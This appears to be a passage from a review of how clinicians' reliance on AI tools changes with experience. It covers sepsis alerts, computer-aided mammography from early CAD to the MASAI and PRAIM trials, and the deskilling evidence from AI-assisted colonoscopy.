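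The 22% difference may reflect existing differences between clinicians rather than the effect of experience, as with the previous users of decision support in Jabbour's experiment. Emergency department staff received most of the first alerts, although the analysis adjusted for where clinicians worked. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to use new tools may explain part of the association. The hospitals also had educators and clinical champions, and the project teams reviewed use through weekly emails, so the figures apply to clinicians who had continuing support as they gained experience.

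### Why prompt responders are a poor comparison

When a clinician confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, sepsis patients received their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner after the alert than when clinicians dismissed it or left it unevaluated for three hours. In a companion study published in 2022, Adams and colleagues found that prompt confirmation was also associated with lower mortality. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, describes the TREWS evidence as coming from a trial, but patients were not randomly assigned to a prompt or late response.

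A clinician who confirms a TREWS alert has judged that the patient has sepsis, and usually orders antibiotics next. Many of these clinicians might have recognised sepsis just as early without the alert. The comparison is therefore largely between patients whose clinicians recognised sepsis and patients whose clinicians either did not recognise it or were too busy to respond.

Suppose patients with obvious sepsis get antibiotics after one hour and patients with subtle sepsis after four, whether or not there is an alert. If 80% of promptly confirmed cases and only 30% of the other cases are obvious, the average wait is 1.6 hours in the first group and 3.1 hours in the second. The promptly confirmed group is treated 1.5 hours sooner even though the alert has no effect on treatment time.

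In the TREWS data, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on sepsis patients who lacked key symptoms or were more severely ill at the time. Severely ill patients are more likely to die under any treatment, so a simple comparison of deaths would favour the promptly confirmed group. The researchers adjusted for symptoms, severity and several other factors, but a health record does not capture everything that makes a doctor suspect sepsis.

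The hospitals switched the system on at different dates between April 2018 and May 2019, which allows a better comparison. Researchers could compare all sepsis patients before and after each start date, and use hospitals where the system was not yet on to account for general trends. This analysis would include patients whose alerts nobody answered, so clinicians' choices about which alerts to confirm could not create any difference it found.

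### Newer studies of AI alerts

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 track how the same clinicians respond to an AI alert from month to month. More often, researchers report clinicians' opinions at two dates or their responses at a single date.

*Long-Term Staff Acceptance of an AI-Supported Radar-Based Bed-Exit Surveillance System* (2026) compares staff ratings from 2021, when a hospital was choosing the technology, with ratings from 2024, after it had entered routine use. The system alerts staff when a patient may be leaving bed. Positive ratings of its usefulness, reliability, support and benefit to patients changed by no more than about 8 percentage points, but ratings of false alarms, disturbance and burden became noticeably worse. Staff can therefore still value a tool while finding its alerts more tiresome. The ratings don't measure whether staff went to the bedside less often.

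The commentary on TREWS also reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial tool. This is far below the 89% for TREWS, though acknowledging an alert and evaluating a patient are different actions. A single year's figure can't show a decline, because staff might have ignored the alerts from the beginning. They would have had good reason to, since the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised many false alarms.

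*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a proposed standard record of each use of a medical AI model, and its trial with BEACON, a model that warns of organ failure in a Swiss intensive care unit. After an alarm for circulatory failure, clinicians ordered blood lactate tests, which can reveal poor circulation, at 1.84 times the rate in matched periods without an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). Some of that difference may reflect visible deterioration that would have prompted a test anyway. Repeating the measurement every few months would still show whether the association between alarms and testing was weakening.

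### Three meanings of a falling response rate

Clinicians may respond to fewer alerts because they are tired of them, because they have become better at recognising false ones, or because there are fewer real problems left to flag. Suppose that at first 40 of every 100 alerts are correct, and that clinicians respond to 90% of the correct alerts and 40% of the false ones. Their overall response rate is 60%. This rate has fallen to 50% in each of the other rows below.

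| Situation | Correct alerts per 100 | Response to correct alerts | Response to false alerts | Correct alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 90% | 40% | 4 |
| Fatigue | 40 | 75% | 33% | 10 |
| Better judgement | 40 | 90% | 23% | 4 |
| Fewer real problems | 20 | 90% | 40% | 2 |

When clinicians respond to fewer alerts over time because of fatigue, they have become less likely to act on a correct alert. The other two explanations don't imply this. If their judgement has improved, they save time without harming patients. If real problems have become rarer, they behave exactly as before, but a larger share of the alerts they see is false. Problems could become rarer because the tool has worked. If prescribers learn from an alert to avoid a dangerous combination of drugs, the alert will appear less often, and in many of the remaining cases they will have a reason to prescribe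 the combination anyway.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a 2025 study, shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. The alerts warned that a patient's genes might make a painkiller unsuitable, and clinicians were more likely to override each additional alert. Fatigue could explain this, but the alerts also appeared for repeat prescriptions, so clinicians could have been sensibly continuing drugs that patients had already taken without trouble.

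Clinicians' response to an alert may also fall because the software has gone wrong. *Electronic Strategies for Tailored Exercise to Prevent Falls* reports on a rule-based alert that prompted clinicians to refer older patients to exercise programmes. The share of eligible patients referred or already exercising fell from 30.2% in July 2023 to 21.1% in December. The low point coincided with alerts misfiring, and after the team corrected the fault, the share rose above 30% and stayed there. Anyone who had looked only at the first six months might have concluded that clinicians were losing interest. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes another hospital system that looks for sharp rises in overrides to find alerts that may be broken.

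*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that during testing of AI Consult in Kenya, developers found that repeated inappropriate red alerts led to alert fatigue.

### Records that would separate the explanations

An override alone cannot identify the cause. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, recommends that managers also monitor how many alerts staff receive, whether the alerts call for action, how quickly staff respond, why they override and what happens to patients. To separate fatigue from better judgement and from a fall in real problems, a hospital would need at least these records:

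- **Whether each alert was correct.** Reviewers should decide this from later tests and the patient's course, without seeing the clinician's response. A fall in response to correct alerts points to fatigue, while a fall confined to false alerts points to better judgement.
- **How common the problem is among all patients, including those without an alert.** If it has become rarer, there is less for the tool to find. If it is as common as before but correct alerts have become scarcer, the tool may be missing more cases.
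- **Each clinician's history with the alert.** A count of earlier alerts allows researchers to compare a person's tenth with their hundredth. Without it, staff turnover can change the average even if nobody's behaviour changes.
- **What the clinician did for the patient.** A doctor may dismiss a sepsis alert and order antibiotics anyway, or acknowledge it and do nothing.
- **The state of the tool and the ward.** This includes the software version, the alert threshold, missing data and the number of other alerts that day.

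A fall in clinicians' response to correct alerts can be difficult to interpret, because these alerts may become harder to recognise as correct over time. If clinicians learn to spot obvious sepsis before the software does, the remaining correct alerts will concern subtler cases, and clinicians may respond to them less often even without alert fatigue. To account for this, reviewers would need to compare alerts on patients with similar symptoms and severity.

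Clinicians can alter a tool's accuracy by leaving gaps in its data. BEACON's predicted risk fell as the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. If staff ordered fewer tests, the model's risk estimates could therefore be too low and its warnings less reliable, even with no change to the software. BEACON's alarms were also frequent just after admission, when doctors were already paying close attention, so the lack of a visible response to an early alarm may simply mean that they already knew about the danger.

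The log must also include alerts that clinicians never saw. Many hospitals allow staff to mute sepsis alerts for a time after the first one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of the Epic model's second version, simulated this muting and found that the model's ability to distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it fell almost to chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered false alarms early on, and the muting that followed hid later warnings that mattered. A response rate calculated only from displayed alerts would leave out these hidden warnings.

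## Computer-aided mammography from early studies to routine screening

The record of how clinicians use software is longer for mammography than for hospital alerts. In 1998, radiologists in the United States began using computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Researchers later compared screening with and without CAD across more than two million mammograms. The early studies were promising, but results from routine use did not confirm them. Some of the software's defenders argued that its users had still been learning.

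### Marks for a second look

According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, work on algorithms to find masses and calcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of breast cancer) began in earnest in the mid-1980s. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first commercial system in 1998. Staff digitised the film, and the software marked areas that resembled cancer. The radiologist was meant to read the whole mammogram before displaying the marks and looking at those areas again. A mark could lead the radiologist to recall a woman for further tests, but a missing mark was no reason to cancel a recall already planned. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, quotes the radiologist Carl D'Orsi giving colleagues this warning.

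In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists reviewed 120 mammograms that earlier readers had judged negative. Thirty-one of the women later had an interval cancer, meaning one found between screening rounds. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without CAD and 42% with it. With CAD, they also recalled more of the women without cancer, 24% compared with 17%.

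That is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected, in a group where a quarter of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, about 4 in 1,000 do. If the same changes held among 1,000 screened women, CAD would produce about 70 more false alarms and detect 0.4 more cancers, or roughly 175 extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected.

Other researchers tested CAD during real screening, often by asking the radiologist to record one decision before seeing the software's marks and another immediately after. Freer and Ulissey published such a study of 12,860 women at one community breast centre in 2001. The highest estimates of the gain in sensitivity from this period were about 20%. But if readers may only add recalls after seeing the marks, sensitivity cannot fall, so this design cannot reveal harm from relying on the marks. A radiologist who knows the marks are coming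 may also search less carefully the first time, which would make the software look better than it is.

David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues had a less encouraging result in 2004. They compared the recall and cancer detection rates of 24 radiologists at an academic practice across 115,571 mammograms, about half of them read with CAD. Neither rate changed significantly with CAD, as the radiologist Wendie Berg told Yee in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*.

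CAD spread anyway, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Congress had voted in 2001 to require Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay for it. *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports three other explanations from Donald Berry of the MD Anderson Cancer Center: manufacturers built CAD into digital equipment, radiologists found the marks comforting, and the marks could help defend against a malpractice suit.

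### Seven facilities that adopted CAD

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary practice. They gathered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in three states, and used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years. The table shows their results, including specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall.

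| Seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Recalls per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the rise in sensitivity, since only 156 cancers occurred among women screened after adoption. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to a milk duct and may never spread, rose by about a third, while detection of invasive cancer fell by 12%, but neither change was statistically significant. Fenton's team estimated that CAD caused about 15 extra biopsies and 157 extra recalls for each additional cancer detected. The number of recalls is close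 to the 175 false alarms per additional cancer implied by the 2003 experiment.

Before adopting CAD, the seven facilities recalled 101 women per 1,000, compared with 112 at the 36 facilities that never used it. A drift back towards the average could therefore explain part of the increase to 132, but not all of it.

### Were the radiologists still learning?

Diagnostic Imaging (2007) reported the objection that radiologists had not had enough time to reach their best performance, and that new CAD users tend to recall more women. The facilities in the study had used CAD for between 2 and 25 months. In an editorial published with the study, the radiologist Ferris Hall called the failure to assess adjustment time a possible flaw, as Diagnostic Imaging noted in a separate commentary. The radiologist Stamatia Destounis told Ridley that the CAD users were less experienced at mammography and were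 still learning how to respond to the marks. They did have less experience, as radiologists with under ten years in mammography read 27% of the mammograms with CAD, compared with 17% at the facilities that never adopted it.

Fenton had three replies. First, the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and a learning curve that long would matter in its own right. Second, excluding the first three months made little difference. The odds of correctly clearing a woman without cancer were 32% lower with CAD when those months were included and 38% lower when they were excluded, whereas learning should have made the reduction smaller. Third, a statistical test for change over time found no sign that the effects were wearing off.

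These replies are weaker than they seem, because each radiologist may have used CAD little during a facility's 18 months with it. The seven facilities had 38 radiologists and 31,186 mammograms with CAD, or about 820 per radiologist. In Yeager's *In CAD We Trust?*, Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, explains why trust takes much longer than that to develop. Among 1,000 women, about four have cancer, and a radiologist may miss one of them. The software puts an average of two false marks on each mammogram, so the one useful mark is among about 2,000 false ones.

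The radiologist must then recognise that mark as useful. Health Imaging's *AJR* describes an experiment in which Nishikawa and colleagues gave eight radiologists 300 mammograms showing 69 malignant lesions, all of which had been missed in practice. CAD raised sensitivity from 55% to 61%. On average, the software correctly marked 13 lesions that a radiologist had overlooked, and the radiologist ignored 9.25 (71%) of them. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer.

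If radiologists in ordinary screening also ignore 71% of the useful marks, each will have on average one success with CAD in about 3,400 mammograms, after looking at nearly 7,000 false marks. About four in five radiologists who had read only 820 mammograms with CAD would have had no successes. Fenton's study was therefore too short to rule out slow learning. But it is unclear why radiologists would learn to use the marks well from such rare successes. They might instead learn to ignore the marks, which would bring recalls back down and remove any benefit.

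### What later data showed

Fenton and colleagues published a larger study in 2011 of 1.6 million film mammograms taken from 684,956 women at 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011) reports that 25 of the facilities had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. After adoption, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician.

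Specificity fell by half a percentage point, compared with three points in the 2007 study. Learning could explain the difference, but so could improved software, a different set of facilities, or an unusually bad result at the original seven facilities.

At a 2011 conference, Nishikawa argued that most studies of CAD used invalid designs (AuntMinnie, 2011). In Nishikawa's view, CAD could at best help users find cancers earlier, and they should not expect it to raise the detection rate. For example, if four new cancers become visible each year among 1,000 women, and radiologists find three immediately and the fourth at the next annual screening, they find four a year. If CAD then helps them find every visible cancer, they find five in the first year, including the one left from the year before, and four in each later year. An evaluator might think the drop from five to four meant that radiologists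 had begun to ignore the CAD marks, even though their behaviour had not changed.

Earlier detection should still mean smaller tumours and earlier stages at diagnosis. In the 2011 study, CAD had no statistically significant association with tumour size or stage after adjustment for differences between the women.

Constance Lehman of the University of Washington and colleagues tested the learning explanation more stringently in 2015. They used 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms. They recalled 8.7% of women when they used CAD and 9.1% when they did not, and detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. The researchers did not measure biopsies.

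| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists: sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| All radiologists: specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 who read both ways: sensitivity | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| The 107 who read both ways: specificity | 89.6% | 90.7% |

When Lehman's team excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, none of the results changed. This is a better test for learning effects than Fenton's three-month allowance, because the period starts from each radiologist's first use in the data and is four times as long. Learning may account for some of the extra recalls in the 2007 study, since later studies found few or none. But it does not explain the lack of benefit, since even radiologists with more than a year's use showed none.

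The results for the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD are more troubling, because their sensitivity was about six percentage points lower with it. Differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain that gap, but differences between the women screened might, because some radiologists worked at one site with CAD and another without it, and some may have used it mainly for harder cases. The radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, probably including about 230 cancers, and the confidence interval for the difference barely excluded no effect. Lehman and colleagues advised caution because the result came from a subgroup analysis.

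If CAD did lower sensitivity, one possible reason is that radiologists took the absence of a mark as reassurance. In an earlier experiment by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to act on visible tumours without calcifications when the software had left them unmarked. Berg told Yee that radiologists might be getting complacent about subtle masses, even though they knew CAD was worse at marking those than calcifications. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss false marks can still feel reassured when there are no marks, so alert fatigue and automation bias can occur in the same person. Neither Fenton's nor Lehman's team compared radiologists' decisions with individual marks, so their data cannot show how often either happened.

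Some large studies were more favourable to CAD. Matthew Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms from his practice and found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008). A British trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers in 31,057 women. One reader with CAD detected 198 of 227 cancers, compared with 199 for two readers.

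Fenton attributed such differences to radiologists using CAD as its designers intended in protocol-driven studies, but perhaps not in daily practice. For example, some looked at the marks before the mammogram. If this explanation is right, the change between early studies and routine use reflects training and supervision as much as time.

### MASAI and PRAIM

Current AI has done better. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University, 2026).

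According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), the first results, in 2023, showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and a later analysis found that it increased cancer detection by 29%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the full results, including interval cancers.

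| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse by this measure. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer reported the 12% difference as a reduction.

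The gain in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. The published figures imply that screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With as many interval cancers as the control group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of about 78%. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from detecting more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused symptoms. Reassuringly, the gain was in invasive cancer and not in carcinoma in situ, the reverse of the pattern with CAD in 2007.

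PRAIM, a German study that Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, followed the introduction of AI into the national screening programme. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists read mammograms from 463,094 women. The software labelled some examinations as normal and alerted radiologists when they had cleared a mammogram that it scored as highly suspicious. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways that statistical adjustment did not remove.

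The main results of both studies are averages over about 20 months of screening and do not separate radiologists' early use of AI from their later use. Gommers and colleagues broke sensitivity down by age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by how much readers had used the AI. A steady average could hide a change in reliance, for example if radiologists accepted more of the AI's correct findings over time but also overlooked more of the cancers it missed.

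Because MASAI assigned women at random, researchers could simply calculate the difference between the two groups for each successive quarter of recruitment. Women joined both groups throughout, so a change in the population would affect both. A general improvement in radiologists' skill would also affect both groups if the same radiologists read for both, although anything they learned from the AI might carry over to mammograms they read without it. Screening programmes that adopt AI for everyone lose this comparison group, but they can still record how many AI-supported readings each radiologist has already done.

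AuntMinnie's *How will AI impact image interpretation process?* reports a speaker's remark based on a count of that kind. Three radiologists each worked at one site with CAD and another without it. The one who had read the fewest cases with CAD had the highest recall rate when using it, and the speaker thought this might reflect an initial learning curve. With three radiologists, the chance of this happening by luck is one in three.

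### Why the old result may not carry over

False marks were the older software's main weakness. In the 2003 experiment, it put at least one mark on 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer. The review of AI in cancer imaging suggests that frequent false marks explain the disappointing results in routine use. Current AI has not caused a similar rise in false alarms. Specificity in MASAI was the same in both groups, and in PRAIM 17.9% of the women recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 14.9% without it. At Fenton's seven facilities, the equivalent figure fell from 4.1% to 3.2% after they introduced CAD. European programmes recall far fewer women than American ones, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the percentages themselves.

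Diagnostic Imaging also summarises a 2025 study of programmes where AI could initiate a recall itself. Those recalls were 85% more likely to find cancer than recalls initiated by one of the two radiologists. If the same is true elsewhere, radiologists will see that the AI is right much more often than CAD users saw that CAD was, and may come to trust it within weeks.

MASAI also used an AI risk score to direct the second reader to the women most likely to have cancer, which can help even when a radiologist ignores every mark. CAD could help only if a radiologist who had already read the mammogram acted on a mark. Some of MASAI's benefit may therefore be less sensitive to changes in reliance than the benefit of CAD would have been.

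But a low score also means that only one radiologist reads the mammogram. If that radiologist comes to trust low scores too much, there is no second reader to catch a cancer the AI missed. The danger is plausible, since the NHS readers in the eye-tracking experiment caught far fewer such cancers with AI than without it, and wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

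Radiologists would be unlikely to notice this change in themselves. At MASAI's rate, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about eight of them followed by interval cancers, diagnosed up to two years later, and some of those cancers would not have been visible at screening. A programme would have to combine results from many radiologists with similar exposure to the AI to find out whether they missed more cancers as they got used to it.

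## AI-assisted colonoscopy and performance once the AI is removed

Colonoscopy researchers have tested whether endoscopists, the doctors who perform the examination, do worse without AI once they are used to it. The large mammography studies did not test this in radiologists. In the colonoscopy studies, some centres switched polyp-detection software on and off from day to day, and others removed it after months of use.

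In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main targets are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, which the endoscopist usually removes on the spot. The AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. According to *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026), a review of randomised trials, endoscopists miss polyps either because they fail to recognise one on the screen or because the camera never showed that part of the bowel. The software addresses only the first problem.

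Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't reflect the size of an adenoma or whether the endoscopist finds more than one in the same patient. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, argues that the rate probably predicts cancer because it reflects how carefully the endoscopist inspects the bowel. If so, software that mainly helps endoscopists find more tiny adenomas could raise the rate without preventing as many cancers as the increase would suggest.

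### Randomised trials and routine use

HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Colonoscopies Tied to Improved Adenoma Detection Rate* (2024) reports that Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The share of adenomas that endoscopists missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1%. Detection of advanced growths, which matter most for preventing cancer, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. In the 13 trials that reported polyp size in enough detail, almost all the gain was in polyps of 5 mm or less.

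Studies of routine use have been less encouraging. MDedge reports that Harsh Patel of the University of Kansas and colleagues pooled eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients and concluded that the software did not improve detection. Detection rates were 44% with the software and 38% without it, and the pooled ratio was 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.28). The analysis therefore did not show a benefit in routine use, but it did not rule out one as large as in the randomised trials, where the ratio is about 1.22.

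The best evidence from routine use comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), which gave computer-aided detection software to randomly selected facilities between October 2022 and February 2023. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 of these facilities with 97 that did not yet have the software, using more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two changes. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 22% higher with the software available (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%).

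Some randomised trials have also found no clear gain from AI, so disappointing results are not limited to routine use. One trial of 3,213 people who had tested positive for blood in their stool found advanced growths in 34.8% with AI and 34.6% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial at expert centres in which AI did not significantly raise the adenoma detection rate in patients with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer.

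### Why the gains differ

Endoscopists in a trial can see when the AI's boxes are on, and may search harder when they are. Patel's team suggested that endoscopists feel pressure to show that the software works. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which endoscopists took longer to withdraw the camera while they had the software. They may have been trying harder, or just examining the areas the software marked. At the VA, however, the detection rate rose with no significant change in withdrawal time, so longer inspection probably does not explain the gain there. The endoscopists in the Lynch syndrome trial also knew when the AI was on, and their detection rate did not rise significantly.

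The choice of centres may also affect the measured gain. Muhammad Ali Butt of the University of Minnesota told GI & Hepatology News that most trials took place at academic centres under fairly controlled conditions (*AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration required one manufacturer to exclude the VA hospital in Palo Alto from its main trial because endoscopists there already had high detection rates. In *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023), four of the hospital's physicians together found adenomas in 80% of colonoscopies without the software and 69% with it. Excluding a hospital like this would make the average gain look larger.

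But a high starting rate does not always prevent a gain. In the nationwide VA study, endoscopists improved by similar amounts whatever their earlier detection rate, including those above 65%. Long experience may limit the gain more than a high starting rate does, though the evidence is thin. In a trial at German private practices, ten endoscopists who had each performed over 10,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without it, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. ReachMD reports that the trial had 914 patients, which is too few to rule out a gain of 7 percentage points.

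Endoscopists in routine practice can also leave the software off. The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe* reports that Patel's team thought this might explain their result. If the software adds 8 points when it is on and endoscopists use it for 60% of patients, the average gain is 4.8 points, almost exactly what the VA found. But about three-quarters of the 124 VA endoscopists who answered a survey said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. At 80% use, the average gain would be 6.4 points, so underuse probably explains only part of the difference. The VA had no record of whether the software was on during each examination, so it could not measure how much underuse mattered.

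The remaining proposal is that endoscopists pay less attention as they come to depend on the software's boxes. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people while they watched 29 short colonoscopy videos, once with polyp-detection software and once without it, three weeks apart. With the software, the median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm per video. In videos that contained only false alarms, it fell from 369 to 330 cm. Participants also mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six videos with the software and four without it. They found 16 of the 17 polyps either way and reacted no faster with the software, although it marked a typical polyp almost two seconds before they did.

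Endoscopists who move their eyes less could be searching less or looking more carefully. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slower eye movement with finding adenomas. But where endoscopists look affects what they find. In a randomised trial of 400 patients, described in GI & Hepatology News' *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, endoscopists who received feedback on their gaze found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% in the control group. Software that narrowed their search could therefore cause them to miss polyps it had not marked.

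Troya's participants changed how they looked at the screen as soon as the software was on, so the experiment does not show attention declining with exposure. The longest study of routine use, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years and found that their detection with the software improved.

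### Four Polish centres before and after AI

A narrower search would be most worrying if it continued when the software was off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that assigned some days to AI and others to standard colonoscopy, and the software switched on or off automatically by date.

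The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before AI was introduced with those from about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction as an induction period. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
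|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but they were too rare for the study to measure a change precisely.

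If AI caused the fall, it did so quickly. The endoscopists averaged only 39 of the 734 AI-assisted examinations each, although they may also have used the software in screening and in the excluded examinations. Unlike surgeons returning from a long break, they had never stopped practising. They therefore seem more likely to have become less attentive on days without AI than to have lost an ability built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that relying on AI may have made the endoscopists less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

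### Did the endoscopists change, or the patients?

The main objection is that the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The date of each later examination determined whether AI was used, so endoscopists could not save it for difficult patients. But patients examined in winter may still have differed from those examined the previous autumn. Sánchez lists general trends, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they kept the periods short to limit such effects, and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for other reasons.

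Patients examined without AI differed between the two periods. Their median age was 59 in the later period, down from 62, which would tend to lower the detection rate because adenomas become more common with age. But 45% were men, up from 38%, and more had sedation, and the researchers expected both changes to raise the rate. Their adjustment barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. However, it divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients, so it could have missed a shift towards patients with fewer adenomas.

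Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have distorted the result. The endoscopists may have been rushing, although the suspension would also have freed some of their time. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, which would help to show whether the endoscopists were rushing.

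The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male endoscopists, the rate fell by 2.9 points, with a confidence interval that included no change. Among the five women, it fell by 15.1 points, from 37.5% to 22.4%. With so few people, this is weak evidence about men and women in general, but a handful of endoscopists may account for much of the result. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others, but it would explain the average fall only if rates had been unusually high overall in the autumn.

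In published correspondence about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. They also agreed with critics that the loss might be larger for sessile serrated lesions, which are harder to spot than ordinary adenomas and did not count towards the detection rate.

### Three detection rates

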